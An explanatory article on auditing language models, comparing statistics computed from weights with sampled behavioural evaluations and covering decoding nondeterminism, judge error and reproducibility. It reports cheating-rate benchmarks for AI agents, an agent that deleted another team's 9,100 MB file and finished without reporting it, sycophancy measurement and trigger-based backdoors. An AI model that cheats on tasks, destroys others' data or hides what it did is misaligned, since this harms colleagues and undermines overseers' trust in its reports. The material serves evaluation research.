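# Auditing language models by their weights and by their sampled behaviour

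## Two ways to measure a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and returns text. Chatbots and agents both run on language models. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies, governments and outside researchers audit these models to learn whether and how often they do harmful or dishonest things.

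An auditor can compute a figure from a language model's weights, the numbers that training produced, or run the model on a set of inputs and score the outputs. A figure computed from the weights is the same each time, while a score from running the model usually varies a little because the model picks its words partly by chance. A steadier figure is not necessarily better evidence, so an auditor has to check steadiness and evidential value separately.

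### From weights to text

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, written θ. A large model has billions of them. Training adjusts them in small steps, and afterwards they stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. The architecture determines which additions and multiplications the model performs with them. Weights and architecture together fully specify what a network does on every input, as Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*.

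The prompt, x, is all the text that goes in, including any system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator puts ahead of the user's words). The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, the logit z, for that token coming next. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

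T is the temperature, which the operator sets. Suppose only two tokens are possible, "yes" with a logit of 2 and "no" with a logit of 1. At T = 1 the probability of "yes" is 73%. At T = 0.5 it is 88%, and as T approaches zero it approaches 100%. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. Picking tokens in this way, under whatever rules the operator has chosen, is called decoding. The finished text is the output, y. Its probability given the prompt, p(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it.

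The weights fix the probabilities, and a random draw determines which output appears. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw but does not quite guarantee the same text every time. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, notes that the result is deterministic only if the implementation is, which depends on the hardware, the numerical libraries and how the machine batches requests.

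A model's setting is everything around the weights when it runs: the system prompt, tools, decoding options, the software harness that connects the model to its tools, and any other agents it interacts with. The same weights can behave quite differently in different settings.

### What an audit has to support

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standards. It distinguishes verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which covers any activity that measures or characterises a system. A measurement by itself is only an evaluation, and an auditor who wants to use it in verification has to name the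 claim it bears on.

"This is the file we released" is a claim about weights, and an auditor can check it with a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file that in practice changes if any number in the file changes. A claim about behaviour, such as "The model cheats on fewer than 1% of coding tasks", has no definite truth value until somebody specifies the tasks, the setting and what counts as cheating. Developers often leave these details open. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the researcher Ajeya Cotra complained that, on the risk of people losing control of AI systems, companies do not make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. Where Cotra is right, the auditor has to start by writing out a claim precise enough to test.

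### The behavioural quantity

A claim about how often a model does something has a standard form. Let D be a distribution over prompts, so that D(x) is the share of cases in which prompt x comes up. Let g(x, y) be a score for output y after prompt x, for instance 1 if the output is a case of cheating and 0 if it is not. The behavioural quantity B is the average score:

B = Σ_x D(x) Σ_y p(y|x) g(x, y)

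The inner sum averages over the outputs the model might give to one prompt, and the outer sum averages over prompts. The setting also affects p(y|x), so an auditor has to hold it fixed or average over it too.

Suppose a model cheats with probability 0.1 after one prompt and 0.3 after another. If the two prompts are equally common, B is 0.20. If the first makes up 90% of cases, B is 0.12. B changes only because D changes; the weights and the scoring rule stay the same. Real shifts can be larger. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% under the baseline prompt and 8.5% under the sternest one, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

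The score g needs as much care as D. It often comes from a judge, a person or another model that reads and scores each output. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark for cheating on programming problems, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tried three versions of g on the same kind of misconduct: a model judge, a set of tests hidden from the agent, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge did very well on unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. Efroni (2026) is warier of both human and model judges. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* plants known loopholes in its tasks so that software can detect whether an agent used one. This makes g more dependable for the planted loopholes, but catching other cheats would still require another method.

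No one can compute B exactly unless the outputs are very short, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible outputs of just 20 tokens. An auditor therefore draws prompts from D, runs the model on them, scores the outputs and averages the scores. This is a sampled behavioural evaluation, and it estimates B with some sampling error.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026, contains a current example. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan publishes a score for each of 20 models, which is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 8.0% and 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in a news article, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents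 Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, that the scenarios span 11 environments, that Gray Swan ran each variant five times, and that the worst score was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

In the formula, D gives each scenario a weight of 1/25, y is everything the agent does in a run, and g is 1 if the run contains cheating. The score doesn't show how cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, and so would a model that cheated in one of every 25 runs of each scenario, though a buyer might feel very differently about the two. The 0.8% figure applies to GPT-6.2 Astra's work in an office only if that work resembles Gray Swan's scenarios and the agent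 runs in a similar setting.

### The weight-derived quantity

A weight-derived measurement is a number m(θ) that the auditor computes from the model's weights θ without giving the model any prompt. Some measurements also use the weights of a reference model, usually the base model that was trained further to produce the audited one, and are written m(θ, θ_base).

The norm of a weight matrix is about the simplest measurement of a model's weights. The weights are stored in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that the model uses to turn one list of numbers into another. If a matrix W has first row (1, 2) and second row (2, 4), its Frobenius norm, a measure of overall size, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is √(1 + 4 + 4 + 16) = 5. Anyone who computes this norm from the same file will get 5, no matter when they do it.

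Suppose the same matrix in the base model had rows (1, 2) and (2, 1). The difference between the two matrices has rows (0, 0) and (0, 3), and its norm is 3. This norm is an example of m(θ, θ_base) and measures how far further training moved the matrix. Developers often store such a change as an adapter, a small set of added weights that alters a base model's behaviour without changing its original weights. An auditor who has the adapter does not need to subtract the base weights to find the change.

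Neither D nor g appears in m(θ), so the auditor does not have to choose prompts, argue about whether they are typical or find a judge. But D and g also connect B to a claim about conduct, and the norm lacks that connection. The matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) also has a norm of 5, yet it turns the input (1, 0) into (4, 2), whereas W turns it into (1, 2). Anyone who offers a norm, or a more elaborate statistic computed from weights, as evidence about behaviour has to establish that connection by argument or experiment.

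### Measurements in between

Many techniques that use the weights also need inputs. An auditor can run the model on a prompt and record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce an output. The auditor can also read the output probabilities directly, without sampling any tokens.

| Kind of measurement | What the auditor must choose | What the auditor needs from the model | Example |
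|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only, m(θ) | The statistic | Weights | Norm of a weight matrix |
| Weights and a reference model, m(θ, θ_base) | The statistic and the reference | Both sets of weights, or an adapter | Norm of the change since the base model |
| Weights run on inputs | Prompts, and what to read off | Activations or exact output probabilities | Probability of "yes" after a given question |
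| Sampled outputs, an estimate of B | Prompts, setting, score and number of samples | Outputs | Share of runs in which an agent cheats |

*Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of fairness audits, measures a model by running its weights on inputs. The study has a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, sort records into two classes, each with its own label word. It takes the logit of each word's first token, subtracts one from the other and converts the difference into a score between 0 and 1. With the logits of 2 and 1 from the earlier example, the score would be 0.73. The score has no sampling noise because no output is sampled. For one-token answers like these, an auditor can compute the inner sum of B exactly, but still has to choose D and evaluate the outer sum.

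With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also use the model's weights, activations and gradients, which measure how much a result would change if a number inside the model changed slightly. There are also levels in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classifies limited access to activations or log-probabilities as grey-box.

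A weight-derived measurement needs the weights, but most of what auditors do with white-box access is not weight-derived. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) list techniques that this access allows, including gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a network's internal workings). A gradient-based attack typically starts from a prompt and uses gradients to alter it until the model misbehaves. Fine-tuning needs training examples. Interpretability work relies heavily on activations, which exist only once the model has an input. Atkinson similarly points out that probes and sparse autoencoders, two popular interpretability tools, depend on a particular distribution of data and can miss behaviour that the data never brings out. How much access auditors should have is disputed, but full access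 alone does not stop an audit from depending on the choice of prompts.

### Four questions about any measurement

A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too heavy illustrates four properties of a measurement. Repeatability is whether the same procedure on the same object gives the same result again. The scale's repeatability is excellent, because it shows the same figure when someone steps on it twice in a row. Reproducibility is whether somebody else, with their own equipment, would get that result too. A neighbour's accurate scale would disagree by 3 kg. Validity is whether the reading reflects the property it is used as evidence of. The scale is wrong about body weight, but it would still show correctly that a person had gained 2 kg since March. Coverage is the share of the relevant cases that a measurement tells us about, and one weighing in January covers very little of a year.

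For language models, repeatability depends on which step the auditor repeats. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, distinguishes re-scoring from re-generation. Applying a fixed scoring rule to stored answers is deterministic, but generating fresh answers under the same configuration may not produce identical text. Reproducibility is harder still. A company that hosts a model can change it while keeping its name, so the cybersecurity audit also records the date and time of its runs. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this also stops other teams from running the same test. Numerical details can matter even when the weights are identical, so *Same Model, Different People* checks the hash of every weight file, then runs the model under several numerical set-ups and counts how often a decision flips.

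Validity can fail in less obvious ways than a constant error of 3 kg. In *Exposure is not manifestation*, Shin (2026) used a language model as a judge to look for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in 720 replies, half of them written under prompts meant to bring the trait out. Only 61% of that half showed it. Shin scored the judge by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judge scored 0.718 against the label "written under such a prompt" and 0.811 against the label "shows the trait". The replies and verdicts were the same, so a reader who sees only "AUROC 0.81" does not know what the judge is good at detecting. The higher figure may also be too high, because another model supplied its labels and the two models may make the same mistakes.

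The greatest weakness of sampled evaluations is coverage. There are far too many possible inputs to test, so evaluators use rules of thumb to choose relevant ones, and Casper and colleagues report that such testing is unreliable for failures that typical test sets miss. An extreme case is a backdoor, a behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a date. If D gives the trigger zero probability, the backdoor contributes nothing to B, and drawing more samples from D will not reveal it. A computation on the weights does not need the trigger, and whatever produces the behaviour must be somewhere in the weight file, though a given statistic may not detect it. However, the file does not include the tools, instructions and other software that a deployed model works with. An auditor who judges the whole system from the file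 alone makes what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, which is to treat an isolated examination of one part as enough to assess the whole.

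## How much a sampled evaluation varies between runs

Part of the variation in a behavioural score comes from randomness in the model's outputs, and averaging over more runs reduces it. The rest comes from the choice of questions, judge and software, and remains however often the same set-up is repeated.

### Chance in the outputs, even at temperature zero

Random decoding is the most familiar source of variation between runs. If a model fails on a prompt with probability p, and each run scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average of k runs has variance p(1 − p)/k. The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true failure rate. For p = 0.5, the standard error is 50 percentage points after one run, 16 after ten and 5 after a hundred.

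Even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), the text can change from run to run. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why. The lab gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

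The cause is rounding. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step, and the computer rounds each sum to a limited number of digits, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

The order in which numbers are added can depend on how busy the server is. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, which its graphics chip (GPU) processes using small programs called kernels. When the batch is large, each core of the chip can compute a whole sum by itself, but when it is small, many cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split each sum among several cores and then combine the partial results. The two methods round differently, which usually has no visible effect. But if the two most likely tokens are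 almost tied, the difference can swap them, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token. Users can't control the other requests in the batch, so the change looks random to them.

Thinking Machines Lab concluded that a model's forward pass is deterministic for a given batch, and that results vary because the batch varies. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results every time, which counts against many engineers' earlier explanation that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. Its conclusion seems to be right in most cases but not all. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt with no other requests in the batch and still got several different texts on an NVIDIA H100 chip with its default attention software. In one case, a logit at the 280th token moved from 24.625 to 24.5, enough to reverse the ranking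 of two candidates. The variation disappeared when they switched that software off.

These differences affect scores much less than they affect wording. Qi and colleagues found that, with ordinary batching, only 52.59% of pairs of outputs matched in full when the other requests changed, but only two of 188 test queries that asked a model to call a software function produced a different call. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only the load on SGLang, a widely used serving engine, and answers changed on 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test. That could move the score by at most 2.5 points, and by less if some answers became right while others became wrong. Models that reason at length before answering are more affected. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a small rounding difference in their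 early tokens can grow into a different chain of thought and affect accuracy. For these models, the batch size and the number and version of the GPUs also matter.

### The fix and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In the attention step, for example, a kernel might divide 1,000 stored entries evenly among however many cores are free. The new version always divides them into three blocks of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical, but generation was slower. A job of 1,000 short completions on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 after some tuning.

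LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the SGLang engine adopted the method within weeks. Speed remained a problem, however. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output could force its whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. It proposes generating text with the faster kernels, checking it, and redoing whatever fails the check.

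Later work tries to avoid changing every kernel. *CoRun* (2026) pads the work so that each stage of the computation always has the same shape, which lets it keep most of the fast kernels. BlockLock does something similar for one protected request at a time and adds less than 1% to the running time of ordinary PyTorch batching, but its guarantee holds only while the batch size stays fixed. Xin and colleagues noticed that engines also choose between kernels according to the batch, and that two kernels computing the same sum may round differently. Their system fixes the few values that determine this choice. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard engines, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes. By late 2026, exact reruns no longer have to be slow, at least for auditors who control the serving software. Auditors who use a company's public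 interface still depend on what the company has installed.

### The choice of test questions

Even a perfectly repeatable run covers only the prompts the auditor chose. Suppose the auditor draws n prompts independently from the distribution D, runs the model k times on each and averages the results. Let p_i be the probability of failure on prompt i, and s_i the observed share of failures in its k runs.

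For a fixed prompt, s_i has mean p_i and variance p_i(1 − p_i)/k. Drawing the prompt at random adds the variation in p_i itself, so the total variance of s_i is Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/k, where E stands for the average over prompts. Averaging n independent prompts divides this by n:

Var(mean score) = Var(p_i)/n + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(nk)

An evaluation's score varies with the choice of prompts and with chance in the model's outputs. Running each prompt more times reduces only the variation due to chance in the outputs.

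Suppose an evaluation uses 200 prompts, and the model fails with probability 0.1 on half of the prompts in D and 0.5 on the other half. The true average failure rate is 30%. If p_i is the probability of failure on prompt i, Var(p_i) is 0.04, because every p_i is 0.2 from the mean. E[p_i(1 − p_i)] is 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25.

| Runs per prompt (k) | Standard error if the prompts are a sample | Standard error if the prompts are the whole population |
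|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 0.9 points |
| No limit | 1.4 points | 0 |

The last column applies when the claim is only about these 200 prompts, as in "the model fails 30% of the time on this benchmark". The first term disappears because the prompts are fixed, and enough runs will make the error as small as needed. A claim about users' requests in general keeps the first term, so rerunning the same prompts can't reduce the standard error below 1.4 points. If the auditor can do 2,000 runs, running 2,000 different prompts once each gives a standard error of 1.0 point, which is clearly better than running 200 prompts ten times each.

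The formula also gives different standard errors for the two imaginary models from the Gray Swan example, which both cheat in 4% of runs over 25 scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as a random sample of office work and each is run 25 times, the standard error is 0.8 percentage points for the model that cheats equally often in every scenario, and 3.9 points for the model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others. The second error is nearly as large as the score, and more runs of each scenario do not reduce it. Adding near-copies of one scenario doesn't help much either, since the formula counts independent prompts. Behaviour too rare to appear in the sample needs other methods.

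Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, does not change any of these standard errors. If the first run gives 33% when the true rate is 30%, a rerun with the same seed on deterministic software will give 33% again.

### The judge

A judge also adds systematic error. Suppose it flags a share s of the real failures and wrongly flags a share f of the good outputs. If the true failure rate is B, the expected measured rate is sB + f(1 − B). With B at 30%, a lenient judge with s = 0.80 and f = 0.05 gives 27.5% on average, and a strict one with s = 0.95 and f = 0.10 gives 35.5%. More samples make each estimate more precise but don't reduce the expected 8-point gap between them.

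*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) measured how much changing the judge can affect an evaluation's results. Five models answered 1,000 questions about cause and effect, each containing a trap such as a hidden common cause, and could then revise their answers after criticism. Two judges, GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2, assessed the same responses. A model counted as sycophantic if it abandoned more than 25% of its right answers and also abandoned more right answers than it corrected wrong ones.

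Three of the five models changed class when the judge was GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from the best class, "discerning", to "sycophantic", because the share of right answers it was judged to have abandoned rose from 17.1% to 33.3%. Criticism gave it a net gain of 30 right answers under GPT-4o and a net loss of 11 under GPT-5.2. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of abandoning right answers fell from 23.4% to 12.7%, so GPT-5.2 was not simply the harsher judge.

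Chang and Geng conclude that weaker judges hide sycophancy. That may well be true, but swapping judges only shows that they disagree, and deciding which is right requires a separate standard, such as careful human labels. The models are also old now. Even so, a score from a single judge carries an error that its standard error leaves out, and scoring the same stored outputs with a second judge is an easy way to see how large that error might be.

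### Implementation choices

Before any model runs, somebody has to decide how to lay out the question, how many worked examples to include and how to turn the output into a mark. Papers often leave these details out. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, tested how far they matter, using three open models of 7 to 9 billion weights (Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Yi-1.5) and five benchmarks related to alignment. They varied four things:

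- the template around the question, with four versions from a bare question to an instruction to think step by step;
- decoding, either greedy or at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7;
- the number of worked examples: none, three or five;
- scoring, either by extracting an answer from the model's text or by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers.

Excluding the combinations that make no sense left 612 cells, each a score for one model on one benchmark in one configuration. Li and colleagues averaged the cells with random decoding over five seeds and kept the test questions fixed, so neither random decoding nor the choice of questions explains much of the variation. For each pair of models, they then counted the configurations in which the ranking differed from the majority ranking.

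| Benchmark | What it tests | Configurations | Largest share against the majority | Orderings of the three models that occurred, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 48 | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 48 | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 48 | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | Needless refusals | 48 | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 12 | 25.0% | 3 |

On every benchmark, at least one pair of models swapped ranks. On XSTest, an evaluator could have produced any ranking of the three models by choosing among reasonable-looking settings. Individual scores also varied widely, with Qwen's on TruthfulQA ranging from 14.0% to 69.3%.

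The table probably overstates somewhat how unstable the rankings are. A reversal counts however small the gap in scores, and the three models score about equally well on ToxiGen, so their order there was bound to be unstable. The two scoring methods also measure different things, namely what a model writes and which listed answer it gives the highest probability. With text scoring alone, the TruthfulQA figure drops to 36.1%, and with probability scoring alone, the ranking never changes. In a small follow-up, larger models from two of the families varied much less on ToxiGen and XSTest, but not on TruthfulQA or BBQ.

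Li and colleagues ran every model in the main grid at four bits per weight. Storing weights with fewer bits, called quantization, lets a model fit on cheaper hardware. In a separate comparison of 54 cells, they also ran the models at 16 bits. The median change was 1.7 points, but Yi's score on XSTest fell by 20.7 points in one configuration. The order of the models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons.

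The choice of evaluation package can matter as much. Li and colleagues ran Qwen on TruthfulQA with nominally identical settings in three popular packages and got 46.0%, 61.7% and 67.7%. The packages may have drawn different questions, and they score answers differently. Bugs can also change scores. An early version of the study's own code cut off the end of long prompts, where the test question was. After they fixed this and seven other bugs, one result changed by 51 points.

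These differences are systematic rather than random. An evaluator who keeps the configuration fixed will get nearly the same score every time, while a team using another configuration will consistently get a different one, so the evaluation is repeatable but not reproducible. Publishing the full configuration helps, and Li and colleagues offer a template for doing so, but they admit that someone who chooses which settings to report can still game it. An auditor can guard against this by fixing the configuration before seeing any scores. None of these settings changes the question itself, and changing its meaning or the situation around it can change behaviour more.

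### Telling a change from noise

Suppose the model with a failure rate of 30% scores 30% on its 200 prompts in March and 36% on the same prompts in June, with one run per prompt in each month. If nothing has changed, each score has a standard error of 2.9 points and the difference between them has a standard error of 4.1 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 6 points. With ten runs per prompt, the standard error of the difference would be 1.3 points, and the same gap would be strong evidence of a change.

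This calculation assumes that the auditor fixed the number of runs in advance. Somebody who keeps testing until a difference shows up will eventually find one by chance. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem with a method based on betting. Its example is a regulator who has certified a model and wants to check, with only black-box access, that the deployed version still behaves the same way.

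The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1. In each round the auditor sends the same prompt to both versions and scores both outputs between 0 and 1, for toxicity, say. A small neural network φ, trained on the earlier rounds, bets on how the two scores b and b′ will differ, and the stake is multiplied by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

Here ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. If the real change is no larger than ε, no betting strategy makes the stake grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the stake after every round, stop when it passes 20, and still raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. If the versions differ by more than ε and the stake grows by 5% a round, it passes 20 after 62 rounds.

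Richter and colleagues tried this on three open models whose safety training they had removed by fine-tuning. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions, and it needed fewer samples to detect more strongly altered ones. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%. But the test only detects changes in the behaviour the auditor scores, on the prompts the auditor sends. Richter and colleagues also warn that it is not designed for isolated changes such as backdoors.

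*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test that detects any change in the meaning of outputs, without needing a behaviour score. The auditor draws k outputs from each of two sources, such as the old and new versions of a model given the same prompt. An embedding model turns each output into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so software can calculate how similar two outputs are. The test compares the similarities among the old outputs with those between old and new outputs, and summarises the difference in one number, the effect size.

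To test whether this discrepancy is larger than chance would produce, the auditor repeatedly shuffles all 2k outputs, splits them into two groups and recalculates the discrepancy. If 9 of 999 shuffles give a discrepancy at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + 9)/(1 + 999), or 0.01. Shuffling reuses the same outputs, so it requires no further calls to the model.

Rauba and colleagues put instructions such as "Act as a doctor" in front of a medical question. GPT-4's answers shifted detectably for a comedian and a conference reviewer, but not for a child, a robot from the future or any of four medical roles. In another trial they compared several models with GPT-4 and found significant differences for only two, although it is hard to believe that the others have the same output distribution as GPT-4. A result of "no significant difference" therefore means only that the test found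 none with this similarity measure and this number of samples. Two replies that differ in a single drug dose may have almost identical embeddings, so a behaviour score that checks the dose would be better for detecting that difference.

### Should a model give one fixed answer?

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues against using deterministic software to run each prompt once at temperature zero and treating the output as the model's answer, because this discards what an evaluation should measure. Greedy decoding keeps only one of the outputs possible under p(y|x). In the paper's example, a recipe continues with "eggs" with probability 0.500 and "butter" with probability 0.499. A deterministic run always produces "eggs" and doesn't show that "butter" is almost as likely. The paper also reports that single deterministic runs in safety evaluations systematically underestimate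 rare but dangerous outputs.

Suppose each failure on the 200 prompts from earlier depends on one token, at which the model either refuses a harmful request or starts to comply. On the prompts with a failure probability of 0.1, greedy decoding always picks the refusal, so the evaluation records no failures. Users who run the model on those prompts at a temperature of 1 will see failures in about one in ten attempts. The greedy score is accurate for temperature zero, so it applies to the deployed model only if that model also runs at temperature zero.

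Joshi and colleagues separate three goals. Bitwise determinism means that repeated runs give identical output. Distributional reproducibility means that the frequencies of different outputs stay the same, even if single outputs differ. Semantic stability requires only that the meaning or the task outcome stays the same. They want the last two to take priority, and they are surely right when the aim is to estimate how often a model does something, since that frequency is an average over the distribution of outputs.

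Exact reruns are still useful for some purposes that frequencies can't serve, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge their value for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits. A developer investigating why an agent deleted another team's file needs to reproduce that run, and a hundred new runs might not include the deletion. If an auditor presents a damaging output and the company denies that its model produced it, a third party can settle the dispute by running the model again, but only if the rerun is exact. Xin and colleagues give this kind of verification as one reason for their work.

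An exact rerun does not require temperature zero, so the two sides conflict less than the title *Stochastic CHAOS* suggests. When Xin and colleagues also fixed the random seeds, models as large as Llama-3.1-70B reproduced their sampled outputs bit for bit, even in different batches. An auditor can therefore sample many outputs for each prompt and record the seeds, which gives both an estimate of the distribution and a way to replay any single case. The replay works only with the same weights, chips, engine version and settings, so whoever runs the model has to keep all of these available for as long as a dispute might arise.

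## What can be computed from the weights alone

A statistic computed from a model's weights varies much less from run to run than a sampled evaluation, though rounding and the analyst's decisions still affect it. Measurements range from a hash, which shows only whether two files differ, to methods that identify what a model learned in its latest round of training.

### Hashes

A hash function such as SHA-256 reads a whole file and returns 64 hexadecimal digits. It works with whole numbers and never rounds, so the same file gives the same digits on any hardware. To check the file, the auditor needs only the file itself and a trusted copy of the expected digits.

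Comparing two hashes shows only whether the files are identical. Changing one weight from 0.50 to 0.51 alters the hash as completely as replacing the whole model, so a mismatch doesn't show how much has changed or whether it matters. Saving the same weights in another file format also changes the hash. To compare only the weight values, auditors can hash each matrix separately, in an agreed order and number format.

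### Norms, spectra and singular value decomposition

The norm sums up a matrix in one number, while singular value decomposition (SVD) gives much more detail. A matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and each list can be treated as an arrow with a length and a direction. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input arrows whose outputs are also perpendicular, and it stretches or shrinks each of them by its own factor. SVD finds these input directions (right singular vectors, v), the corresponding output directions (left singular vectors, u) and the factors (singular values, σ). The list of singular values, from largest to smallest, is the matrix's spectrum.

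Suppose fine-tuning changes a matrix from rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) to rows (13, 6) and (13, 13). Real changes are far smaller, but whole numbers are easier to follow. The difference ΔW has rows (12, 4) and (11, 12), and its decomposition takes three steps:

1. Multiply ΔW by its own transpose, ΔWᵀΔW. The result has rows (265, 180) and (180, 160).
2. Find the eigenvalues λ of this matrix. The diagonal adds up to 425, and 265 × 160 − 180 × 180 is 10,000, so λ² − 425λ + 10,000 = 0. The solutions are 400 and 25, and their square roots, 20 and 5, are the singular values.
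3. Find the directions. The input (0.8, 0.6) comes out as (12, 16), which is 20 × (0.6, 0.8). The input (0.6, −0.8) comes out as (4, −3), which is 5 × (0.8, −0.6).

Fine-tuning has therefore mainly pushed the matrix's output along (0.6, 0.8), most strongly for inputs that point along (0.8, 0.6). The squared singular values add up to the squared norm, 425, so this direction accounts for 400/425, or 94%, of the change.

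WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that grew out of work by Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, reduces each layer's spectrum to one number. It takes the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW and fits a power law to the largest ones, which means assuming that the density of eigenvalues falls in proportion to λ^−α. If the tail starts at λ_min and contains n eigenvalues, the usual estimate of the exponent is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λ_i / λ_min)

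For a spectrum with a tail of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the exponent α is 1.96. If the analyst starts the tail at 2 instead, α is 2.44. WeightWatcher picks the starting point by a fixed rule, so its output is repeatable, but another reasonable rule would produce a different exponent. Its documentation treats values between roughly 2 and 6 as a sign of a well-trained layer, but the arithmetic alone can't support that claim about quality.

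Describing a spectrum in words is even less repeatable. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, decomposed the output matrix of three open models with five lines of code. This matrix turns a model's final activations into one logit per token.

| Model | Largest singular value | Second largest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.66 | 107.16 | 3.82 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.43 | 22.88 | 5.92 |
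| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.76 | 11.44 | 1.90 |

Anyone with the files can check these figures, but their interpretation is less reliable. Miyashita writes both that Gemma's spectrum follows a power law and that it does not. Miyashita also interprets the three spectra as reflecting three design philosophies, and suggests that Gemma's makes its output easier to control, but does not test this on any output.

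### Tokens that look untrained

Each token in a model's vocabulary is represented inside the model by a row of weights called its embedding. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, often using different text from what the model is trained on, so some tokens hardly ever appear in training. A model given one of these tokens later may behave strangely. The best-known of these "glitch tokens" is " SolidGoldMagikarp".

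*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) shows how to use a model's weights to find tokens that never appeared in its training data. Many training recipes use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The embedding of a token that never appears gets no other updates, so it drifts towards zero, and the token can be identified by its embedding's small norm.

This test doesn't work for models that use one matrix for both input and output, because training adjusts every token's output weights at every step. It pushes the weights of all tokens that are never the right answer in a similar direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of a few tokens known to be unused, then ranked every other token by its cosine distance from that average. The cosine distance between two vectors a and b is 1 − a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 0 if they point the same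 way and 1 if they are perpendicular.

Both statistics can be computed from the weights, though the second also needs a list of known unused tokens. Each produces a ranking of tokens with no natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo ran the model on the top 2%, using prompts designed to make it repeat each token. They counted a token as confirmed if the model always gave it a probability below 1%.

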